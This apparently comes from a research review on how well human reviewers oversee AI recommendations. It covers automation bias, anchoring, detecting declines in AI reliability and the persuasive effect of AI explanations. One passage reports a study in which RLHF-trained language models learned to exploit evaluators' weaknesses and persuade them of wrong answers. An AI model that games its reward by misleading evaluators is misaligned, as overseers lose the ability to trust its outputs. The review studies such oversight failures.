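*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far experts moved towards an AI's assessment in computational pathology, where software helps specialists judge tissue samples. The average weight of advice was 0.51, meaning they moved about halfway, and they moved further under time pressure. This is what we would expect if adjustment stops too soon, but experts who sensibly averaged two equally good opinions would also move halfway, and someone with less time to look has more reason to rely on the AI.

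Reviewers can also misjudge evidence they have already seen. In two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues, reported in Digital Health Insights, an AI classified fictitious patients as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The patients were in fact all equally sensitive, and the physicians saw whether each one recovered. Their judgments of the treatment still followed the AI's labels. In the second experiment the treatment had no effect, and the physicians failed to notice that too. They did no better than the lay people in an earlier study.

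### Where radiologists look

Eye tracking can show whether an AI's answer changes how a reviewer searches. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, compared how radiologists read screening mammograms with and without AI. According to Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, the radiologists with AI looked longer at lesions, covered less of the breast and made more accurate diagnoses. A news summary, *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, also reports that they spent less time on the rest of the breast but describes coverage as unchanged. A narrower search helps when the AI points to the right place but becomes dangerous when the cancer is somewhere else.

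In their own pilot study, Matsumoto and colleagues found that radiologists searched chest X-rays more widely when boxes marked suspected lesions. Three radiologists read 180 X-rays twice, once with boxes and once without. The researchers placed the boxes to mark 80% of the lesions. Where a box was correct, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. However, they always read the version with boxes first, so they may have been quicker without boxes partly because they had already seen the images.

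The eye-movement analysis left out the X-rays on which the boxes were wrong, but the published accuracy figures include them.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lesions found where the system showed no box (of 12)** | | | |
| Reading without the system | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Reading with the system | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| **Healthy X-rays passed despite a wrong box (of 12)** | | | |
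| Reading without the system | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Reading with the system | 11 | 2 | 10 |

Radiologist 2 missed most of the lesions that the system had missed, including at least six that this radiologist found when reading without it. Radiologist 2 was also the fastest reader, with or without the system. The other two radiologists found slightly more lesions with the system than without it. Together, the three found 17 lesions with the system and 20 without, but these totals don't show how differently they behaved. Twelve X-rays are too few for firm conclusions about any of them.

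*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, with 82.3% correct when the suggestion was right, but still only 45.5% when it was wrong. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so we can't tell how many of the misleading cases the radiologists would have classified correctly on their own.

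### Choosing job candidates with a biased AI

Employers often rely on human review to catch unfair AI recommendations. In one survey, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, the research behind that announcement, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such review works. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates to interview for a job. Two candidates were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and all four had work histories of similar quality. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose either two White candidates and one other, or one White candidate and two others.

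Participants had four minutes for each of four jobs. They saw no AI recommendations for the first job and simulated recommendations for the other three. A neutral AI recommended one White candidate and one non-White candidate. A severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. A moderately biased AI preferred White candidates at the rates real language models had, and Wilson and colleagues reversed those rates to create an AI with the opposite preference.

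| AI's recommendations | Mostly White choices, high-status jobs | Mostly White choices, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the others | 25% | 23% |
| Only the others | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, or with a neutral one, people showed no significant racial preference. With a moderately biased AI, they favoured each group about as often as the AI did. They resisted severe bias slightly but still followed it about 85% to 90% of the time.

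A low opinion of the AI did little to reduce its influence on people's choices. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues found that participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for a high-status job when the AI recommended only non-White candidates. Participants gave these ratings after making their choices, but the result suggests that an organisation cannot rely on reviewers' scepticism to keep their decisions independent.

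The experiment gives weaker evidence about whether people overlook what they would otherwise have found. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie, and no single choice was a mistake. The unfairness appears only across many decisions, so a participant who saw one severely biased set of recommendations could hardly have recognised a pattern. Reviewers did not remove the bias, perhaps because each saw too little of it rather than because they had stopped reading the résumés.

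### Wrong advice from an AI or from a colleague

Medical cases have better and worse answers, so they offer a clearer test. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

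Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all the harm occurred in the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Physicians could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of each group did.

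Training and free choice evidently did not protect these physicians from bad advice. However, under the trial's registered plan, *Trust or Verify?*, both groups received AI advice, and only its correctness varied. Without an unaided group, we can't tell whether an AI that is wrong in half of all cases is worse than no AI.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source has this effect. If so, a colleague's mistaken diagnosis would mislead a physician in the same way, and calling the result automation bias blames the machine for an ordinary weakness of human judgment. Human review would be no safer, since the physicians still missed the errors, but teaching people to distrust AI would do little to help.

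To test the reply, researchers have to give people identical advice and change only its apparent source. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examines data from a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou that did this. People changed their beliefs by similar amounts whether the advice was labeled "human" or "AI". This supports Zwaan and colleagues, though the 2026 paper calls the evidence only suggestive.

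Some sources do carry more weight than others, however. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments in which 977 people decided which scientific abstracts to include in a literature review. An AI's approval or disapproval consistently swayed them. A prestigious journal's name had little effect, except that it led people to include more irrelevant papers. The two cues are not quite comparable, because the AI's appraisal directly answered the participants' question, while a journal's name is only a hint about quality.

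#### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

To test the label's effect on professional reviewers, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A randomly chosen label attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always wrong. It was too low in the harsh version, where the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, and too high in the lenient version, where the student had one right and deserved 2. The teachers also had a list showing which answers were correct, so they needed no special skill to work out the fair mark.

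Each teacher then gave a mark, and Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three marks away.

| Version | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

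When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger with the AI label, after adjusting for factors such as the teachers' subject, region and experience. Without this adjustment, it was about 14% larger. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

The experiment therefore shows extra deference to an AI only when marks are too low. Teachers were more willing to leave such a mark unchanged when they thought an AI had given it. This does not show that people generally trust AI more than other people, although Monash University's headline was *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* correctly limits the result to harsh marks. The experiment also does not show that teachers are more sceptical of a lenient AI than of a lenient colleague. The estimate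 for lenient marks is so imprecise that its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, though a separate test did find that the label's effect differed between the harsh and lenient versions.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that a strict AI seems more competent, so teachers are less inclined to correct it. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. But they asked about ability only after the teachers had given their marks, so some teachers may have rated the grader highly to justify leaving its mark alone. Teachers also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's on average, even in the harsh version, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation.

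The results mostly support Zwaan and colleagues. Even with harsh marks, the distance under the colleague label was more than four-fifths of the distance under the AI label, so the label accounts for only a small part of what went uncorrected. But there was no group without a suggested mark, and some of the remaining distance may not be due to anchoring. A generous teacher might give a student with one right answer more than 2 marks even without seeing a suggestion.

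### Whether the AI answers first

If seeing an AI's answer first distorts the search, the AI should have less influence on people who have already studied the evidence. In line with this, *First Impressions* (2026) found that an AI summary influenced shoppers' ratings of a product more when they read it before other users' reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence whether shoppers read them first or second, so coming first does not give every kind of information extra weight. Opinions of a product have no correct answer, so we can't tell from this experiment which order led to better judgments.

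In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared clinicians who saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis with clinicians who saw it afterwards. Those who saw it first scored only three points higher overall, which could easily be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. But they scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

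This doesn't rule out anchoring. The AI alone scored about as well as the clinicians did with its help, so being drawn towards its answer would usually have improved theirs. Clinicians who had already committed to a diagnosis may have been slower to give it up. After they saw the AI's answer, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. To learn which order helps people catch errors, Everett and colleagues would have had to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

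The two groups also received somewhat different advice. When the AI answered second, it sometimes still repeated the clinician's diagnoses despite instructions to disregard them. This may have made its advice less useful, which could explain part of the advantage of hearing from the AI first. Having reviewers answer first may protect their independence but reduce the AI's, unless the system hides their answer from the AI.

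### Advice that fits a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reports three public administration experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. People overrode the algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The researchers did not find this pattern in the third experiment, which they ran with Dutch civil servants soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.

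Reviewers might reject the AI's surprising errors but accept those that confirm their prejudices. This selective adherence would make review less useful than an average catch rate suggests, because the accepted errors are ones that an unaided reviewer would also be likely to make. The AI's bias and the reviewer's would then reinforce each other.

In the hiring experiment, by contrast, people followed the AI about as readily when it favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs as when it favoured White ones. Those who considered its recommendations unimportant changed their choices by 4 percentage points on average when the AI's severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise the familiar kind of bias and guard against it. A reminder about stereotypes may also help. Participants who took a test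 of unconscious associations before choosing made less stereotyped choices than those who took it afterwards, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The results may conflict because the experiments gave people different reasons to disagree with the algorithm. In the hiring task, the candidates were equally good, so nothing in their résumés contradicted the recommendation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's participants had evidence against the advice and used it. If that is the explanation, the AI's answer influences reviewers most in close cases, where a reviewer working alone would be unsure.

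### Varying source, correctness and order together

Each of these experiments lacks a comparison that another includes. Qazi and colleagues varied whether the advice was right, but not where it came from. Goulas and colleagues varied the source but gave only wrong marks, always first. Everett and colleagues varied the order but planted no errors.

A more decisive experiment would vary all three factors. Reviewers would judge the same cases with advice that comes from an AI or a colleague, is right or wrong, and arrives before or after their own first answer. That makes eight groups, and a ninth would receive no advice, to show what reviewers find by themselves.

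If wrong advice lowered the catch rate equally under both labels, Zwaan and colleagues would be right that the source doesn't matter. If it did more harm when reviewers saw it before forming their own answer, that would be evidence of anchoring. If it did as much harm when they saw it afterwards, deference would be the more likely explanation, because they would have abandoned an answer they had reached independently. The groups given right advice would show how much accuracy an organisation loses by delaying the AI's answer.

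The experiment would need about 350 independent judgments in each group, or about 3,150 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%. Goulas and colleagues' sample of teachers was less than half that size. Recruiting enough physicians would be harder, though each could judge several cases.

Researchers have already used parts of this design with medical professionals. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) asked 372 Danish doctors to judge cases before and after seeing a test result, labelled as either an AI prediction or an ordinary dipstick test with the same accuracy. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues) tracked the eyes of ten NHS breast-screening readers to study the effect of incorrect AI suggestions. Adding eye tracking to the larger experiment would distinguish reviewers who never looked at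 the decisive evidence from those who looked at it and still accepted the wrong answer.

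## Do reviewers notice how reliable the AI is?

The case for deferring to an AI assumes that reviewers know roughly how often it is right. If their estimate tracks its actual reliability, they will rely on a good system, check a poor one closely, and resume checking when a good one gets worse. Pessimists doubt this, because trust built over months of correct answers may persist after the AI becomes less accurate. Researchers on team cognition could add that one reviewer sees too few cases to notice a decline that would be obvious from a whole department's records.

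Knowing the AI's overall error rate helps a reviewer decide how much to check. Choosing which answers to check also requires some idea of which ones are likely to be wrong. For example, a doctor may know that a tool misreads one scan in ten without knowing which scans it is likely to misread.

### What reviewers go by

Reviewers who lack a measured error rate for their own cases have to estimate it. They may go by the accuracy the developer reports, how the first few cases turned out, the mistakes they have noticed, how confident the AI sounds, or how long and fluent its answers are. All of these can mislead. The developer measured accuracy on other cases, the first few cases may have been easy, and a model can write a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.

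The mistakes reviewers notice are an imperfect guide to an AI's reliability, because some mistakes are harder to recognise than others. Suppose two AI systems each make 40 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a reviewer spots 90% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones. The first system makes 30 easy errors and 10 hard ones, so the reviewer sees 28. The second makes 5 easy errors and 35 hard ones, so the reviewer sees 8. The second system seems more than three times as reliable, although it is wrong just as often and the reviewer misses 32 of its errors, compared with 12 of the first system's.

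### Trust after a visible error

People can react strongly to the errors they do see. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003), students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted it more. Such an explanation could also restore trust in a bad aid, because it doesn't make the aid more accurate.

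*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people abandon a machine even when it outperforms them. In one task, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done, and chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some had seen the model's forecasts next to the true results, some had seen only their own, some had seen both, and some neither.

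The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's in the business-school task, and 90% to 97% larger in a second task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. In most of the studies, this was true even of participants who had seen the model outperform the human forecaster. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model every time the researchers tested this, but seeing people's larger errors clearly lowered confidence in people in only one of four studies.

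In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference, for advice from an algorithm over advice from people. They asked 202 people to estimate someone's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, and let them revise. The average weight of advice (how far people moved toward it, from 0 to 1) was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. The algorithm label also increased reliance on the advice when participants predicted song rankings and whom a stranger would find attractive.

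The two results are compatible because the participants had seen different things. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Neither had Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, which also preferred the algorithm, as Logg and colleagues point out. The alternatives to the algorithm also differed. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm's advice with other people's, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when participants had to give up their own estimate. People seem to start out favouring a machine and then lose trust quickly when they see it make a mistake.

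How reviewers learn about the AI's record may matter too. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) re-examined experiments in which people seemed to prefer human medical providers to automated ones. People preferred the human only when the two had equal records, and clearly preferred the automated provider when they knew it performed better. A summary of performance leaves out individual failures, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw them one by one. The business-school model missed by about 23 percentile places on average, so those participants saw many errors. Reviewers of an AI that is right 95% of the time would see far fewer.

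People still under-rely on newer AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public rejected correct AI advice 45.1% of the time and cadets at the US Military Academy 44.4%, even on easier rounds where they could see the right answer for themselves.

### Learning from outcomes

People can learn a lot about an AI when feedback is quick and reliable. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and were told immediately whether it was. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence scores followed one of four patterns.

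| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when the AI was right) | 42% | 69% |

People learned within 50 trials to correct for an AI that was consistently overconfident or underconfident. Reversed confidence scores were harder to correct for, and 44% of the group that saw them failed to learn the pattern.

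Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two rules. The first converts the AI's stated confidence into the accuracy that the person perceives:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = trust + sensitivity × log-odds of stated confidence

The second updates trust after each outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − perceived accuracy)

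A similar rule updates sensitivity. At the start, participants took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about 65% accuracy. A correct answer therefore exceeded their expectation by 0.35, while an error fell short of it by 0.65. At the same learning rate, one error would lower trust nearly twice as much as one success would raise it. This may help explain why trust falls so fast when a machine that people expected to be right is wrong.

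The second rule works only if reviewers find out whether the AI was right, because otherwise they have no difference to learn from.

### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI gets worse. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They first read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers then made the AI's recommendations correct for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last stage, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction. The published procedure includes no feedback on whether a classification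 was right.

In the first stage, the physicians were right on 81.5% of recordings with the AI's help, but they would have done better by copying its answers. In the second and third stages, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians judging without it. In the last stage, the AI was always wrong and the physicians were right on 58.3% of recordings, so they caught 58.3% of its errors and accepted about four in ten of its answers.

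Only 6 of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether they had noticed changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. The physicians evidently rejected many individual answers without concluding that the system was failing, and a hospital that relied on them to report the fault would have heard from few of them.

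Half of the physicians had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to catch more errors, but in the last stage it classified 52.1% of recordings correctly, against 64.6% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The difference in how the groups' accuracy changed over the four stages was larger than chance would readily explain, but the last-stage gap alone would not be statistically significant by the usual threshold, going by the published averages and spreads. The experiment gives no reason to think that answering first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

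The physicians who answered first often gave up a correct answer of their own. Their unaided classifications stayed about as accurate throughout, but their confidence in those classifications fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

Such doubt is reasonable at first, because a highly accurate AI will be right in most disagreements. But the number of disagreements is also evidence of how reliable the AI is. Suppose a physician is right on 75% of heart sounds and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. The physician should disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about 3 recordings in 10, but with an AI that is always wrong on 7 or 8. Anyone who counted their disagreements could have suspected the AI, though perhaps only in the last stage.

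Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the physician and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the physician alone. The physicians failed the first standard while the AI was good and the second once it became poor. However, the four stages always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed. Real faults may also be subtler than a fall to zero, and so harder to notice.

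### The same AI with and without feedback

The heart-sound experiment had no comparison group that learned the correct answers, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included one. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In one experiment, it argued for the right answer in either all or none of a student's first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence. Half of the students, chosen at random, learned the right answer after each conversation.

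| Share of students who adopted the wrong answer in the fifth conversation | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, the students relied much more on the model with the better record. Without feedback, a model's record made no clear difference to how much they relied on it, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

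Feedback also made students much more likely to accept the model's first error after it had been right four times, at 67% compared with 38% without feedback. Students who received feedback had learned the model's record correctly, but they could not tell from it that this particular answer was wrong. Reviewers who know an AI's average accuracy may be the most likely to accept a reliable AI's rare mistakes.

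Some students noticed a difference in reliability but did not act on it. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated how often a model was incorrect on a seven-point scale, giving an average of 4.0 to one that had always been wrong and 3.0 to one that had always been right. When they were unsure about a question, they were still about equally likely to adopt either model's answer (89% and 90%). Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, observed that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates three ways in which feedback can fail: the person's stated belief does not change, it changes too little, or it changes while reliance stays the same. An organisation that only surveys its reviewers' trust would miss the third.

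These experiments used the model to persuade, which most AI tools are not built to do. But a hint with no argument produced the same pattern on a smaller scale, so persuasion cannot be the whole explanation. With feedback, 25% of students followed a wrong hint from a source that had been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

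### Agreement as a substitute for the truth

A reviewer who never learns the true answer can still compare the AI's answers with their own. If each case has two possible answers and the two judges' errors are unrelated, then

agreement rate = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

where a is the AI's accuracy and p is the reviewer's. In the earlier example of an update that cut the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, agreement with a reviewer who is right 70% of the time fell by only 12 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the reviewer would need records of about 260 cases before the change and another 260 after it. With the true answers, about 30 cases before and 30 after would be enough.

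Agreement with the AI is an even weaker signal of its accuracy when the reviewer is less able. Someone who is right half the time will agree with the AI in half of all cases, however accurate it is. Shared errors and anchoring weaken the signal further, because both produce agreement even when the AI is wrong.

Better-informed reviewers can, to some extent, judge an AI's reliability by whether it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people learned which human advisors were more accurate without any feedback, partly from how confidently the advisors agreed with them. In their own experiments, Jones and colleagues chose the questions so that the model agreed with each student in two of the first four conversations, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement therefore carried no information about the model's accuracy, and competent reviewers at work may do better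 than these students. But they would need to track how often the AI agreed with them over many cases.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it inaccurate. According to their summary, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the inaccurate advice misled both radiologists and doctors in internal and emergency medicine, though the radiologists less so.

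### When reviewers' choices shape the feedback

People can fail to learn from outcomes even when they see every one. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians kept believing an AI's false patient labels. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, half labelled "highly sensitive" to a drug and half "barely sensitive". They chose whether to give the drug to each patient and then rated how well it worked on a scale from 0 to 100.

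| | "Highly sensitive" | "Barely sensitive" | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug that worked (105 physicians)** | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Drug that did nothing (118 physicians)** | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of how the AI had labeled them. Because the physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others. The AI's labels would have seemed correct to a physician who looked only at recovery rates, even though the difference came from which patients the physicians chose to treat.

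In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. Physicians had to compare treated and untreated patients to discover that the drug was useless, but on average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. Vinas and colleagues found that physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it as more effective. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since physicians who believed in the drug would also have used it more.

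The task was artificial, because real doctors have more information about their patients than a label. But many real reviewers also see outcomes only for some of their decisions. A manager who follows an AI's advice to reject an applicant never learns how that person would have done in the job, so wrongful rejections don't lower the AI's apparent accuracy.

### Confidence, fluency and length

Reviewers who don't learn whether an AI's answers were right can also judge an answer by how it is written. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people can tell from the writing. Participants saw answers from three language models, with the models' usual explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to the answers,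 which users normally don't see.

For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models contained useful information about their own errors that the text did not convey to readers. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

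Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a second set of experiments, people scored 54% on this with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

People did respond sensibly to such phrases. Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, and people judged the model's accuracy better on those responses. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, because they seldom knew the right answer when they doubted the model's. This matters less in oversight, where a reviewer who doubts an output can often send it to someone who knows more.

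Even a model that reported its confidence faithfully would leave many errors hidden. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example of a model whose stated confidence closely matches its average accuracy. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by dropping doubtful answers, that model would also have to drop more than half of its correct ones. The paper cites an average score of 79%, across 30 combinations of model and task, on the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used. The confidence scores in Li and Steyvers' experiment would have exceeded 99% on the same measure, so people will find real models' confidence scores much harder to learn from.

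Fluency misleads people most when they know little about the subject. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, who used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made lay people trust the AI's diagnosis whether or not it was correct. The effect was much weaker, but still present, among people with clinical training.

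Training can make style an even poorer guide. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, gave an early demonstration. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for output people rate highly. Models trained with an imperfect reward learned to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answer was wrong. For comparison, the researchers rewarded a model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Accuracy rose, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong output grew far less than under the imperfect reward. The model's explanations for correct answers to questions were often unconvincing, so evaluators chose "unsure" more often.

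Those results concern older models, and the size of the effect in current ones is uncertain. Jones and colleagues' more recent experiments suggest that people would struggle to recognise the effect. Students who had learned from feedback that their model was usually wrong still thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as following instructions to mislead them.

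## Do the AI's explanations help reviewers or replace their reasoning?

Reviewers can learn little from an answer's style about whether it is right, so they may also want the AI's reasons. Seeing these reasons might help them find errors, because a wrong answer usually rests on something specific, such as a misread date or a faulty step, that a reviewer can object to. The reasons might instead give the reviewer a coherent account of the case, and a reviewer who finds that the account makes sense might never look for another that fits the evidence better.

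An AI's verdict alone can shift a reviewer's answer towards it. An explanation can also change which facts seem important to the reviewer and what they seem to mean. Research on juries offers a theory of how this happens.

### Judging evidence by the story it fits

In the 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie studied how mock jurors reach verdicts. The jurors arranged the evidence into a story about what had happened and why, and filled the gaps with their own inferences. They did not weigh each item separately and add up the results.

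In Pennington and Hastie's story model, jurors build one or more stories from the evidence, learn what each possible verdict requires (murder requires intent, for example), and choose the verdict that best matches the story they have accepted. They accept a story more readily if it covers most of the evidence and is coherent, meaning plausible, complete and free of contradictions. They are also more confident in it if no other story fits as well.

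In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), Pennington and Hastie gave students the evidence from a murder trial and varied only its order. Each side's evidence came either in the order of events, which makes the story easy to see, or in the order witnesses had testified.

| Share of students who voted guilty of murder | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
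| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

The share of guilty verdicts ranged from 31% to 78%, although the facts were the same. When both sides used the same order, the share was similar whichever order they used, so the advantage came from being the only side whose story was easy to follow.

An AI's explanation often gives the reviewer only one side of the case. Suppose an AI recommends refusing an insurance claim for a flooded kitchen because the customer increased their cover a month earlier, waited nine days to report the damage and has no plumber's invoice. These facts suggest that the customer staged the flood, but they would also fit a customer who increased the cover at the annual renewal, was on holiday when the pipe burst and asked a neighbour to fix it. A reviewer who starts from the AI's account will see the missing invoice as a sign of fraud, while one who starts from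 the other account would not expect an invoice. The first reviewer could confirm all three facts and still wrongly refuse the claim.

If this reviewer writes "increased cover, late report, no invoice" in the file, a supervisor will see what looks like the reviewer's own reasoning and may repeat it. The AI's explanation has then become a shared account, one explanation of a case that several reviewers repeat as their own.

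### Screening proposals with and without reasons

To separate the effect of an AI's reasons from the effect of its recommendation, experimenters have to show some reviewers the recommendation alone. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues did this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with 228 screeners, 72 of them experts. The screeners decided whether each of 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve met the minimum standard for the next round. Some criteria were objective, meaning that facts could settle them, while others called for personal judgment.

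The experiment had three conditions. Screeners worked without AI, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of the three conditions.

Screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those without it. The AI's rationale made no difference when it recommended passing an entry or failing it on an objective criterion. But when the AI recommended failing an entry on a subjective criterion, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

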